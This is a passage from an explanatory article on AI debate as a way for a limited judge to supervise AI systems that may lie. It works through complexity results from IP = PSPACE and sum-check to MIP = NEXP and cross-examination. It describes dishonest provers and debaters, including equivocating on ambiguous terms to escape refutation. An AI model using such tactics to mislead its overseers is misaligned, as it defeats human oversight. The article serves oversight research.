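# Which claims could a limited judge check by AI debate? Limits from complexity theory

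## Judges, provers and complexity classes

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot settle unaided. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either picks the winner. For example, an AI might claim that a large piece of software has no input on which it fails, when the person who has to rely on that claim cannot check it. What could that person establish by questioning the AI, or by having a second AI argue against it, if either AI may lie?

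Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied a simplified version of the question of which claims a limited judge can check. Arora and Barak's textbook, *Computational Complexity* (2007), begins its chapter on the subject with the setup that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff described in 1985, in which a powerful party tries to convince a weaker one of a theorem. A theorem should have a proof exactly when it is true. The powerful party may compute for as long as it likes, but the weaker party's work must be easy.

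Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) applied this idea to AI in *AI safety via debate*. In their game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One agent's win is the other's loss. For example, if Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, Alice can object that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can reply that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They showed that if the judge is a fast algorithm and the agents are arbitrarily clever, the game can settle every problem in PSPACE, a large class that theorists believe goes far beyond what the algorithm could solve alone. But they wrote that "These complexity class arguments are analogies only", did not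 expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE, and left it to experiment whether people make good enough judges. The analogy gave them a reason to hope that the strength of the models, rather than that of the supervisor, would limit what debate could settle.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has a research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, that lists what the institute wants from complexity theory: conditions under which a supervision scheme has good equilibria, proofs that some schemes cannot work, and bounds on error. The institute considers every debate protocol so far insufficient in some way.

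### The judge and the provers

A decision problem is a set of yes-or-no questions of the same form, such as "is this number prime?" asked of each number. The size n of a question is roughly the number of symbols needed to write it down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on the worst input of each size n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Most theorists accept polynomial time as the mathematical stand-in for "feasible", a convention that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* traces to Cobham and Edmonds in 1965. Exponential time, around 2^n steps, traditionally counts as infeasible because each extra symbol doubles the work.

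Only a whole family of questions can be difficult in this sense. Any single yes-or-no question has a trivial fast algorithm that prints the right answer, even if nobody knows what that answer is. So "this claim is in the class" refers to all claims of that form, at every size.

The judge is the limited party who must decide whether a claim is true. Most of the technical literature calls the judge the verifier. In the theory, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, usually one that can make random choices. A prover tries to convince the judge and may lie. Debaters are two provers who argue for opposite answers, and each gains only at the other's expense.

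A protocol (the rules for who sends what to whom) needs two properties. Completeness means that the judge accepts true claims with high probability when the prover is honest. Soundness means that the judge rejects false claims with high probability whatever a dishonest prover does. Arora and Barak require the judge to accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false claims with probability at most 1/3. The exact figures hardly matter, because the judge can make the probability of error as close to zero as desired by repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict.

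A taste test illustrates how an interactive proof works. Marla claims she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink to pour into which of two unmarked cups. Marla then tastes both and names them. They repeat this 50 times, and Arthur accepts her claim only if she is right every time. If she can taste the difference, she always passes, a property called completeness. If she can't, she has to guess, and her chance of passing is 1 in 2^50, or about one in a quadrillion. This low chance of accepting a false claim is called soundness. Arthur doesn't need to be able to taste the difference himself, but he must keep each coin toss secret until Marla has answered.

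Most of the classical theorems also assume optimal play, meaning that every prover finds and follows its best strategy, however much computation that takes. This is a very strong assumption about an AI system, and much of the later work on debate is an attempt to do without it.

An oracle is a black box that answers questions of some fixed kind in one step. Theorists use oracles to represent abilities they don't want to analyse, which for researchers on debate means human judgement. A theorem relativizes if it stays true whenever all parties get the same oracle, and some important theorems do not. For example, a judge who questions a single prover can settle every problem that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time, but Bouland and colleagues have built an oracle for which this is false, as Lance Fortnow reported on his blog, Computational Complexity (*Open No More*, 2026).

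### The classes

A complexity class is the set of decision problems that a given type of algorithm or protocol can solve within a given limit. Eleven classes are enough to follow the results on debate.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- BPP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with the help of coin tosses, erring with probability at most 1/3 on any input.
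- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a string of polynomial length that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and no "no" has one.
- coNP is the mirror image of NP: every "no" has such a certificate and no "yes" has one.
- MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, differs from NP in that the algorithm checking the certificate may toss coins and err with small probability.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
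- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to some polynomial in n.
- NEXP is NP scaled up: every "yes" has a certificate that may be exponentially long and takes exponential time to check, and no "no" has one.
- R contains the decidable problems, those for which some algorithm always halts with the right answer, with no limit on time or memory.
- RE contains the problems for which some algorithm halts and confirms every "yes" but may run for ever on a "no".
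- coRE is the mirror image of RE, with an algorithm that halts and confirms every "no" but may run for ever on a "yes".

The known inclusions put most of these in a line:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ MA ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ R ⊆ RE

BPP lies between P and MA, and coNP lies between P and PSPACE. R is the intersection of RE and coRE, because searching for a confirmation of "yes" and a confirmation of "no" in parallel will eventually find one of them.

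An algorithm with polynomial memory can solve an NP problem by trying each certificate in turn and erasing it before the next, so NP is inside PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many states, so it either stops within exponential time or loops forever, which puts PSPACE inside EXP. The step from MA to PSPACE is less obvious. Lecture notes from the University of Washington place MA inside Σ₂P, the class of problems about whether there is an x such that every y passes a quick test. In the 2018 analogy, this is a debate of two statements. A search with polynomial memory can try every pair of statements, so MA is also inside PSPACE.

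### A ladder of claims about a program

The classes are easier to tell apart with one running example, a series of claims that an AI might make about a computer program. Later claims are generally harder to check than earlier ones.

| Claim about the program | Class |
|---|---|
| It gives a bad output on this input | P |
| Some n-bit input makes it give a bad output | NP |
| No n-bit input makes it give a bad output | coNP |
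| It wins a bounded game against every opponent | PSPACE |
| An exponentially large table that satisfies its local rules exists | NEXP |
| It eventually halts | RE |
| It never does X | coRE |
| It halts on every input | above both RE and coRE |

If the program runs in polynomial time and a quick test can tell bad outputs from good ones, the judge needs no help to check a claim about whether the output on one given input is bad. The judge can run the program on that input and test the output.

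If the claim is that some n-bit input triggers a bad output, the input is the certificate. Finding it may be extremely hard, but a prover who names it has proved the claim. Formal mathematics works the same way, because a proof checker can quickly check a finished proof, however long it took to find. Fortnow notes in another post, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that P = NP would in theory let us efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Much of the AI mathematics of 2026 is of this kind. When OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who had proposed the hypothesis, called the first version he received completely unreadable, according to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. OpenAI had nonetheless verified the result with the proof checker Lean, because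 a certificate can be checked without being understood.

Many safety claims say that *no* n-bit input triggers a bad output, and a prover has no obvious evidence to show for a claim of this form. With n = 100 there are about 10^30 inputs, and a judge who tested a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. Particular programs may have short safety proofs, but theorists do not believe that such proofs exist in general. A second prover helps. If the claim is false, an opponent who gains by refuting it can name a bad input, so under optimal play the opponent's failure to name one shows that the claim is true.

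The game rung assumes a game like Go with a limit on the number of moves. Perfect play depends on whether a player has a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until that player wins. Searching this tree takes exponential time but little memory, since the search can erase one branch before it starts the next. The program on this rung may run for any length of time but may use only polynomial memory. If it had to move in polynomial time, the claim would be easier, because only the opponent's choices would vary. A losing game would then be a short refutation, which puts the claim back in coNP. Removing the limit on moves makes the problem harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the question of who can force a win in chess on an n × n board in EXP.

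For NEXP, the program sets the rules for filling in a table of 2^n cells by accepting or rejecting the contents of each small group of neighbouring cells. The claim is that the whole table can be filled in so that the program accepts every group. The filled table is a certificate, but at n = 300 it has more cells than the observable universe has atoms, so no judge could read it all.

The remaining claims put no limit on running time. If a program halts, running it will eventually show this, though nobody can say in advance how long to wait. If the claim is that a program never does X, running it can refute the claim but never confirm it. The claim that a program halts on every input is harder to check than either, because no finite amount of running can confirm or refute it. There are infinitely many inputs to test, and if the program runs forever on one of them, a finite run can't show that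 it will never halt.

### Which gaps are theorems

An inclusion such as P ⊆ NP leaves open whether the two classes differ. A few pairs are known to differ. The hierarchy theorems of the 1960s and 1970s show that a large enough increase in the time limit always makes more problems solvable, so P ≠ EXP and NP ≠ NEXP. Turing's proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem shows that R ≠ RE.

P ≠ NP, P ≠ PSPACE and PSPACE ≠ NEXP are all conjectures, although the first is widely believed. P is known to differ from EXP, so at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXP must lead to a strictly larger class, but nobody knows which. This uncertainty matters for debate because, if P were equal to PSPACE, a judge could settle every claim in PSPACE, including the bounded game, alone in polynomial time, and the debaters in the 2018 analogy would add nothing.

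AI has not changed this so far. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems in mathematics, but none brought P versus NP any closer to being solved. In November Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had long regarded as a major step towards results like P ≠ NP. Fortnow calls it the most important complexity result of the year, but he explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it supplies no technique for separating the ordinary classes. In a post of 3 December, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he wrote that he does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by people or machines. This forecast should perhaps be given little weight, because he has also written that he did not foresee AI finding proofs so soon and has given up predicting what it will prove next.

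### Reach and ceiling

A protocol reaches a complexity class if it can settle every problem in that class, and the class is a ceiling if the protocol can settle no problem outside it. The two claims need separate proofs.

A judge who tosses no coins and questions a single prover for as many rounds as polynomial time allows can check exactly the claims in NP. Every claim in NP can be checked because the prover can send the certificate. No others can, because the judge's questions all follow from the claim and the earlier answers, so the prover could write out the whole exchange beforehand. The judge could then confirm that the questions are the right ones and that the exchange ends in acceptance. The transcript is therefore itself a certificate, as Arora and Barak point out, and follow-up questions can help the judge only if the prover is unable to predict them.

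"AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al.) proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer. This result concerns only what debate can decide in principle. It assumes that the debaters play optimally and that the theorist can choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas human judges cannot be tailored in this way. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the rules of debate do not prevent right answers, but much weaker evidence that trained systems and human judges would reach them.

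Ceilings are more robust in one respect, because they usually hold for provers with unlimited computing power. In those cases, neither better training nor a cleverer model can raise the ceiling, but changing the rules can. When a coin-tossing judge questions one prover, the ceiling is PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute the prover's best strategy. That argument no longer works when there are several provers who cannot communicate with one another.

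### What growth leaves out

All of these statements describe how work grows with n, not constant factors or the work needed at any particular size. An algorithm that takes 2^1000 · n steps therefore counts as feasible, although nobody will ever finish running it. Exponential growth counts as infeasible even when an algorithm takes only 2^(0.000001n) steps, which is two steps on an input of a million symbols, where an n² algorithm needs a trillion.

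The recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that an algorithm can beat a theoretical bound without being faster in practice. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions (clauses) on three variables each. It held that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's algorithm needs fewer for every such c once n is large enough, because its exponent grows like n · log log n / √(log n), as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory. A problem can also be easier in practice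 than its complexity class suggests. 3-SAT is as hard as anything in NP, yet existing solvers cope well with many of the instances that come up in practice, because a problem's class depends on the worst input of each size, which can be much harder than the usual one.

The same gap exists between a polynomial-time judge and a person. A protocol in which the judge takes n^20 steps fully meets the theory's standards, but the judge would need 10^40 steps for a claim 100 symbols long.

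## One prover, or two debaters who hear everything: PSPACE

IP, short for interactive proofs, is the class of problems that a judge can settle by tossing coins and questioning a single prover. Such a judge can settle only problems in PSPACE, and Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the judge can settle all of them.

The result surprised theorists, who had believed that IP was not much larger than NP, according to *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992). Nobody knew how a single prover could establish coNP claims in general. Fortnow and Sipser had built an oracle relative to which some coNP claims have no interactive proof, so a proof that coNP lies in IP would need a technique that does not relativize. *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (Babai, 1990) describes how that view was overturned within a month. On 27 November 1989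 Noam Nisan emailed some friends a protocol that used several provers. On 13 December he and three colleagues announced one that needed a single prover and covered all of coNP, and on 26 December Shamir announced the full theorem, IP = PSPACE.

Two debaters reach the same class by a much shorter argument, but the judge then has to rely on them for more.

### Turning a formula into a polynomial

The one-prover method starts with counting. A logical formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a prover claims that exactly k settings of the variables make a formula true. The case k = 0 covers the safety claims in coNP. For such a claim, the judge writes "this input makes the program give a bad output" as a formula, with extra variables for the intermediate steps of the computation, and the prover claims that no setting makes it true.

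Checking settings one by one could take 2^n evaluations. The protocol avoids this by letting the variables take values other than true and false. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and then replace

- "x and y" with xy,
- "not x" with 1 − x,
- "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

The resulting polynomial agrees with the formula whenever every variable is 0 or 1. It also has a value when x is 40, although 40 has no logical meaning. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. This keeps the numbers short. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 with this arithmetic form a finite field.

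For example, the formula "x1 or not x2" has the polynomial 1 − (1 − x1)x2. The formula is true at three of the four settings, all except x1 = 0, x2 = 1, so the polynomial's values at those four settings add up to 3.

The extra values make lies easier to find. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If a prover sends a false polynomial, it is therefore wrong at nearly every point in a large field, and a judge who picks a point at random will almost certainly pick one where it is wrong. In a plain table of 2^n true-or-false entries, by contrast, a single wrong entry could change the count, and random checks would almost never find it.

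### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol removes one variable in each round. The prover first leaves x1 open as an unknown X, adds up the polynomial over all 0/1 settings of the other variables, and sends the result, a polynomial g(X). The judge checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total, then picks a random number r from the field and asks the prover to justify the value g(r). This claim has the same form as the original, but with x1 fixed at r and one fewer variable to sum over. When no variables remain, the judge evaluates the original polynomial at the random point, without help, and compares the result with the last claimed value.

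For "x1 or not x2" over the field of 101 elements, the honest prover claims a total of 3. With x1 left as a variable X, the polynomial equals 1 when x2 = 0 and 1 − (1 − X) = X when x2 = 1, so the prover's first message is 1 + X. The judge checks that the message's values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total, 1 + 2 = 3, and picks, say, 40, where the message equals 41. The prover now has to show that the polynomial with x1 = 40 sums to 41 over the two settings of x2, and sends 1 + 39X, where X now stands for x2. The judge checks that 1 + 40 = 41 and picks 7. At 7, the message equals 1 + 39 · 7 = 274, which is 72 modulo 101. The original polynomial also equals 72 at x1 = 40 and x2 = 7, so the judge accepts.

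Suppose a cheating prover claims a total of 4, which would mean that the formula is always true. The cheater can't send the honest message 1 + X, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so it has to send another line, such as 1 + 2X, whose values add up to 4. The two lines meet at only one of the 101 points, X = 0. If the judge happens to pick 0, the remaining claim is true and the cheater succeeds. If the judge picks 40, the cheater has to defend the value 81 when the true value is 41, and must send a second false line, which again has one chance in 101 of being right at the judge's next point. Over the two rounds, the cheater succeeds with probability at most 2/101, just under 2%.

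*Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, proves that with n variables and messages of degree (highest power) at most d, the cheater's chance of success is at most dn/p. The prime p should exceed 2^n, since otherwise a false count could leave the same remainder as the true one. A larger prime makes the cheater's chance as small as the judge likes. For a formula of 100 variables and 300 clauses, no message has degree above 300, so with a prime just above 2^100 the chance is below one in 10^25. The judge needs 100 rounds of arithmetic to check a claim that covers roughly 10^30 settings.

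Lund and colleagues originally worked with the permanent, a sum of N! products computed from an N-by-N table of numbers. If the table records with 0s and 1s which of N boys and N girls are willing to be paired, its permanent is the number of ways to pair everybody off. Their judge repeatedly faces several claims about the permanents of smaller tables. If the original claim was false, at least one of these is false too, but the judge doesn't know which. To merge two claims into one, the judge treats the two tables as points in space, draws a line through them, and asks the prover for a polynomial that gives the permanent at every point on the line. The polynomial has to match both claims. If either claim is false, the polynomial is wrong too, and so its value at a random point on the line is almost certainly wrong. The judge replaces the two claims with a single claim about that value.

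### From counting to all of PSPACE

PSPACE problems, which need more than counting, correspond to quantified formulas. Every variable in such a formula comes with "there is" or "for every", as in "there is an x1 such that for every x2, x1 or not x2".

A halving argument shows why these formulas are enough. If an algorithm with S bits of memory stops, it does so within about 2^S steps. It gets from its starting state to an accepting state in that time exactly when there is a halfway state such that, for each half of the run, it gets from the start of that half to the end in half the time. Repeating the halving about S times leaves a single step to check. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) uses this argument to turn a computation with limited memory into a short sequence of alternating choices.

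Quantifiers, like "and" and "or", can be written as arithmetic. If g is the polynomial for the rest of the formula, "for every x" becomes g(0) · g(1) and "there is an x" becomes 1 − (1 − g(0))(1 − g(1)). In the example, "for every x2" gives 1 · X = X, and "there is an x1" then gives 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1, so the quantified formula is true. A prover could try to justify this value by removing one quantifier per round, as in the sum-check.

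Each quantifier can double the polynomial's degree. After n quantifiers the degree may be around 2^n, and no prover could send such a polynomial to a polynomial-time judge. Shamir solved this problem by rewriting the formula. Babai explains that the rewriting keeps renaming the variables so that none passes through more than two "for every" steps, which keeps the degrees low.

Alexander Shen later found a simpler solution, which Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011) works through in full. Powers of 0 and 1 are still 0 and 1, so replacing X⁵ with X doesn't change a polynomial's value when X is 0 or 1. The protocol makes such replacements after every quantifier, each in its own round. The round starts with a claimed value, at some point r, for the polynomial after the replacement. The prover sends the polynomial from before the replacement. The judge draws the straight line through that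 polynomial's values at 0 and 1, checks that the line gives the claimed value at r, and then picks a fresh random point at which the prover has to justify the polynomial it sent.

Katz shows that the cheater's overall chance of success is at most (3mn + n²)/q for a formula with m clauses and n variables, where q is a prime. With 100 variables and 300 clauses, the protocol takes 5,150 rounds, and a prime near 2^100 again keeps that chance below one in 10^25.

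### Two debaters

A quantified formula is already a game for two debaters, so it needs no translation. Alice argues that the formula is true and chooses the values of the "there is" variables. Bob argues that it is false and chooses the values of the "for every" variables. They choose in the order the variables appear, and each hears everything the other says. The judge then puts the chosen values into the formula and evaluates it. The formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does. In the example, Alice chooses x1 = 1, and Bob has no winning reply. If the formula began "for every x1 and every x2" instead, Bob would win by choosing x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.

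This is essentially the whole proof that Irving and colleagues give that debate reaches PSPACE. Every PSPACE problem translates into quantified formulas, so the judge only has to evaluate the final formula.

They also describe debates that look less like logic, such as one about how many primes there are below some large number. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16. There are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits her three into two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges 8–11. She then claims one in 8–9 and one in 10–11, and Bob challenges 8–9. Alice now has to say which of the two is prime, and she picks 9. The judge checks that 9 = 3 · 3, and Bob wins. A debate about all numbers of up to 100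 bits needs only about 100 halvings.

The same halving works for a simulation that runs for exponentially many steps, as long as it is deterministic and its state stays small. Alice gives the simulation's state at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

The prime debate has much the same structure as the sum-check. In both, a claim about exponentially many things is reduced to a series of smaller claims, and a false claim at the start forces a false claim at the next stage. But the debate depends on Bob to find the false smaller claim, whereas the sum-check uses a random number to carry the error forward. If Bob had wrongly pointed to the range from 0 to 7, Alice would have been defending a true count of four and would have won despite her false total.

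The sum-check therefore gives a stronger guarantee than debate. It protects the judge from a false claim whatever the prover does, and needs a capable prover only to get true claims accepted. A debate protects the judge only if the debater on the right side plays well enough. However, the debate's judge tosses no coins and does no algebra. This is an advantage when the judge is a person, because the algebraic method needs the judge's test written out as a formula.

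### A fixed number of statements

In the theorem, the number of statements can grow with the size of the question. If the rules fix the number in advance, the judge can use debate to decide fewer kinds of questions. Here Alice speaks first, and H stands for the judge's polynomial-time test of the question q and the statements.

| Statements | Alice wins under optimal play if | Class |
|---|---|---|
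| 0 | H(q) accepts | P |
| 1 | there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| 2 | there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
| k | k alternating choices, starting with "there is", end in acceptance | Σ_kP |
| polynomially many | the same, with the number of choices growing with q | PSPACE |

With one statement, the judge reads a single written answer and any attached explanation, then accepts or rejects. The answer serves as the certificate, so the class is NP. Irving and colleagues compare this to ordinary reinforcement learning from human judgements. A trained system may find answers its supervisor could never have found, but the supervisor must be able to recognise a good one unaided. If Bob alone speaks, the class is coNP, because he wins by naming a counterexample.

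One two-statement question is whether some setting of a program's options makes the program safe on every input. Alice names the setting, Bob names an input, and the judge runs the program. A three-statement question is whether there is a setting such that, for every attack, some countermeasure from a fixed list repairs the damage.

The classes with a fixed number of alternating choices form the polynomial hierarchy. Chandra and colleagues showed that its levels correspond exactly to machines that alternate between the two kinds of choice a fixed number of times. Theorists believe that each level is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all the levels above would equal them too, which is called a collapse of the hierarchy. So a rule that ends every debate after six statements, whatever the question, probably gives up most of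 what debate can do in theory.

A single prover gains much less from a few extra rounds. Babai had proved that any fixed number of messages, if at least two, gives the same class as one random challenge from the judge and one reply. This class, AM, lies within the second level of the hierarchy, and it does not contain coNP unless the hierarchy collapses. A single prover with a fixed number of rounds therefore probably cannot prove in general that there are no bad inputs. The sum-check protocol can use somewhat fewer than one round per variable, but Lund and colleagues point out that a version with a fixed number of rounds would collapse the hierarchy.

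### Why neither format goes beyond PSPACE

All the debates that could follow from a question form a tree, in which each branch is one possible next statement. A finished debate has value 1 if the judge would choose Alice and 0 if the judge would choose Bob. Working backwards from the finished debates, each earlier point gets its value from its branches. It takes the highest value where Alice speaks, because she will choose the best branch for her, and the lowest where Bob speaks. The value at the root is the result if both debaters play optimally.

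An algorithm can explore the tree depth first, erasing each line of debate before it starts the next, as in the search for perfect play in Go. It has to store only the current line and the best result so far at each turn along it. With 20 statements of 100 bits each, there are 2^2000 possible debates, but each is only 2,000 bits long. Chandra and colleagues proved that, in general, the memory needed grows only in proportion to the length of the game. A debate before a polynomial-time judge has polynomial length, so an algorithm can always compute its result in polynomial memory.

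For a single prover, Katz uses the same tree, except that the judge's turns take the average over the judge's possible messages, weighted by their probabilities. The prover's turns still take the highest value. The value at the root is then the highest probability of acceptance that any prover could achieve. By completeness and soundness, this probability is high for a true claim and low for a false one, so computing it shows whether the claim is true. If the judge keeps the coin tosses secret, the algorithm can still find the weights by running through every sequence of tosses consistent with the messages so far, which takes a very long time but little memory.

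So no prover needs more than polynomial memory to play perfectly, given enough time. A prover with abilities beyond PSPACE, even one that could solve the halting problem, could not convince the judge of anything more. Letting the debate's judge toss coins does not help either, since it only adds averages to the tree. The argument depends on everybody hearing everything, because each choice in the tree may depend on all earlier statements. If the provers could not hear one another, the value at the root could be higher than they could achieve.

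### The claims that stay out

The ceiling excludes several claims from the ladder about a program, but only some of the exclusions are certain.

Debate can't settle whether there is an exponentially large table satisfying the program's local rules only if PSPACE ≠ NEXP, and it can't settle chess on an n × n board with no limit on the number of moves only if PSPACE ≠ EXP. Both inequalities are conjectures. If either pair of classes were proved equal, debate could settle the corresponding claims under the same rules.

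Debate can never settle the halting claims. If it could settle whether an arbitrary program eventually halts, then exploring the debate tree and reading off the result would be an algorithm for the halting problem, and no such algorithm exists. For the same reason, debate can't settle the claims that a program never does X or that it halts on every input.

This changes if the program runs on a given input with only S bits of memory in total. It has at most 2^S states, so it either does X within 2^S steps or never does. Alice and Bob can settle which by repeatedly halving the time interval, so "never does X" is then in PSPACE as long as S is polynomial in the size of the question. Real computers do have limited memory, but applying the theorem to them assumes a judge who can read descriptions of their entire memory.

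### Who can play optimally?

So for problems up to PSPACE, both formats are limited by the players' ability rather than the judge's. In the sum-check, the honest prover's first message already requires summing over half of all the settings for each of two values of X. Lund and colleagues left open whether a prover who only had to answer yes-or-no questions about satisfiability could prove the coNP claims. A perfect debater would likewise need to solve the PSPACE problem under debate.

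Irving and colleagues argue for debate by comparing it to Go, where a novice who could not judge a single move can still count the score at the end. If both players are perfect, the score shows which side had a winning position at the start. If they are merely strong, the score is better evidence of who played better than of who started ahead, and a debater with the right answer can likewise lose to a more skilled opponent.

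## Questioning provers separately: EXP and NEXP

If the judge questions two provers who cannot communicate with each other, it can check claims up to NEXP instead of only up to PSPACE. In the ladder of claims, NEXP is the class of the claim about an exponentially large table.

A prover who hears the whole exchange can fit each answer to what came before, but an isolated prover sees only its own questions, so it can't adjust its answers to what the judge asks the other prover. It might as well have chosen its answer to every possible question in advance. The full list of answers may have 2^n entries, far too many to send, but the judge can look up any entry by asking that question.

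### A table that nobody can send

A standard problem in NEXP concerns a formula with around 2^n variables and a similar number of clauses, each a condition on three variables. The formula is too long to write out, but a small circuit describes it by producing any clause when given that clause's number. The claim is that some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Its certificate is a table that lists true or false for each variable. Every problem in NEXP translates into one of this form.

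Suppose Carol and Dave both argue that the formula can be satisfied. They have agreed on a strategy in advance but can't communicate during the questioning. *Quantum space, ground space traversal, and how to embed multi-prover interactive proofs* (2022) describes a standard test for formulas of ordinary size, and the judge can try it here too. The judge picks a clause at random, asks Carol for the values of its three variables, and asks Dave for the value of a randomly chosen one of the three. The judge accepts if Carol's values make the clause true and Dave's value matches hers.

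A formula with two variables per clause shows why the judge also needs Dave. No setting satisfies all four of "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". Carol alone could pass every time by answering "both true" when asked about the first clause and "both false" when asked about the last. Dave doesn't know which clause Carol has received, so his answers form a fixed table, say true for both variables. That table violates "not x or not y". When the judge picks this clause, Carol has to contradict the table on at least one variable to satisfy it, and half the time the judge asks Dave about that variable. The judge therefore catches them with probability at least 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8. After 40 repetitions, their chance of passing every one is about 0.5%.

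With M clauses of three variables each, the chance of catching a lie in one run can be as low as 1/(3M). That is good enough for a thousand clauses but useless for 2^100, because the table may violate only one clause and the judge would almost never pick it.

### Making a single error visible

Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved this problem in 1991 by combining the two provers with the sum-check protocol. *Lecture 26*, a set of notes from the University of Maryland, follows their proof. In outline, it goes like this:

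1. The provers extend the table. Each variable has an n-bit number, so the table assigns a 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. Exactly one polynomial in n unknowns agrees with the table at all of these points and has degree at most one in each unknown. It also has values at all the other points of a large finite field.
2. Carol claims that the number of broken clauses is 0. This number is a sum over exponentially many clauses, so the judge runs the sum-check with her. At the end, the judge needs the value of the extended table at a few random points.
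3. Carol supplies these values. The judge picks one of the points at random and asks Dave for the value there. Dave hasn't heard the sum-check, so he can't fit his answer to what Carol has said.
4. Dave's answers might not come from a polynomial of the right kind. In some runs, the judge therefore asks Carol for the values at three points that differ in only one coordinate, checks that they lie on a straight line, and asks Dave about one of them. Dave can't tell which kind of run he is in.

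Further checks make sure that the original entries are 0s and 1s. If the formula can't be satisfied, every table breaks some clause, so Carol's claim of 0 is false. In each run, the sum-check carries this error to random points, where the judge has a reasonable chance of finding it even if the table breaks only one clause in 2^100.

MIP, short for multi-prover interactive proofs, is the class of problems that a coin-tossing judge can settle by questioning provers who cannot communicate with one another. The 1991 theorem states that MIP = NEXP. *Quantum space, ground space traversal, and how to embed multi-prover interactive proofs* records that two provers and one round of questions are enough for every problem in NEXP, with a chance of accepting a false claim below 2^-r for any polynomial r.

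Questioning the provers separately is certain to let the judge check some claims it could not settle alone, because P ≠ NEXP is a theorem. This is not certain for public debate.

### Why NEXP is also the ceiling

Dave must give the same answer on every branch where he has heard the same questions, so an algorithm has to consider his whole table of answers at once. The game-tree method from the PSPACE proof doesn't work here because it chooses the best answer separately on each branch.

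*On the Power of Many One-Bit Provers* (2013) works out the size of these tables for provers who each answer one question with one bit. A judge who tosses r coins can send each prover at most 2^r different questions, so k · 2^r bits are enough to describe the strategies of all k provers. Since r is at most polynomial, the tables are at most exponentially large. Longer answers and more rounds make the tables larger, but their size remains exponential because everything a prover hears and says has polynomial length.

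The tables can serve as a certificate. An algorithm can check them in exponential time by running the judge on all 2^r sequences of coin tosses and counting how often it accepts. Some set of tables makes the judge accept at least 2/3 of the time if the claim is true, and no set makes it accept more than 1/3 of the time if the claim is false. Choosing tables at random does not help the provers, since a random mixture does no better than the best tables in it. Every problem in MIP is therefore in NEXP, however powerful the provers are.

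### Cross-examination

Carol and Dave argue for the same answer. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found a way to get similar power from two opposing debaters by questioning several copies of one of them.

Their team at OpenAI had spent late 2019 running debates between people about physics problems, and dishonest debaters kept using ambiguous terms to avoid being refuted. In one example, an iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a tub. A debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't imply that water spills. If it means the ice and air together, the displacement doesn't change. The debater can use whichever meaning suits the step being challenged, and explaining the trick to the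 judge may take more words than the rules allow.

Under cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of the opponent taken from the moment of an earlier statement, which knows nothing about what has happened since. An AI developer could make such a copy by running the model again from a saved state. The questioner may ask several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. A dishonest debater who made an ambiguous statement must then either settle on one meaning, so that the honest debater knows which step to attack, or risk a visible contradiction.

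The mechanism applies directly to the exponentially large formula. Suppose Alice argues that it can be satisfied and Bob argues that it can't.

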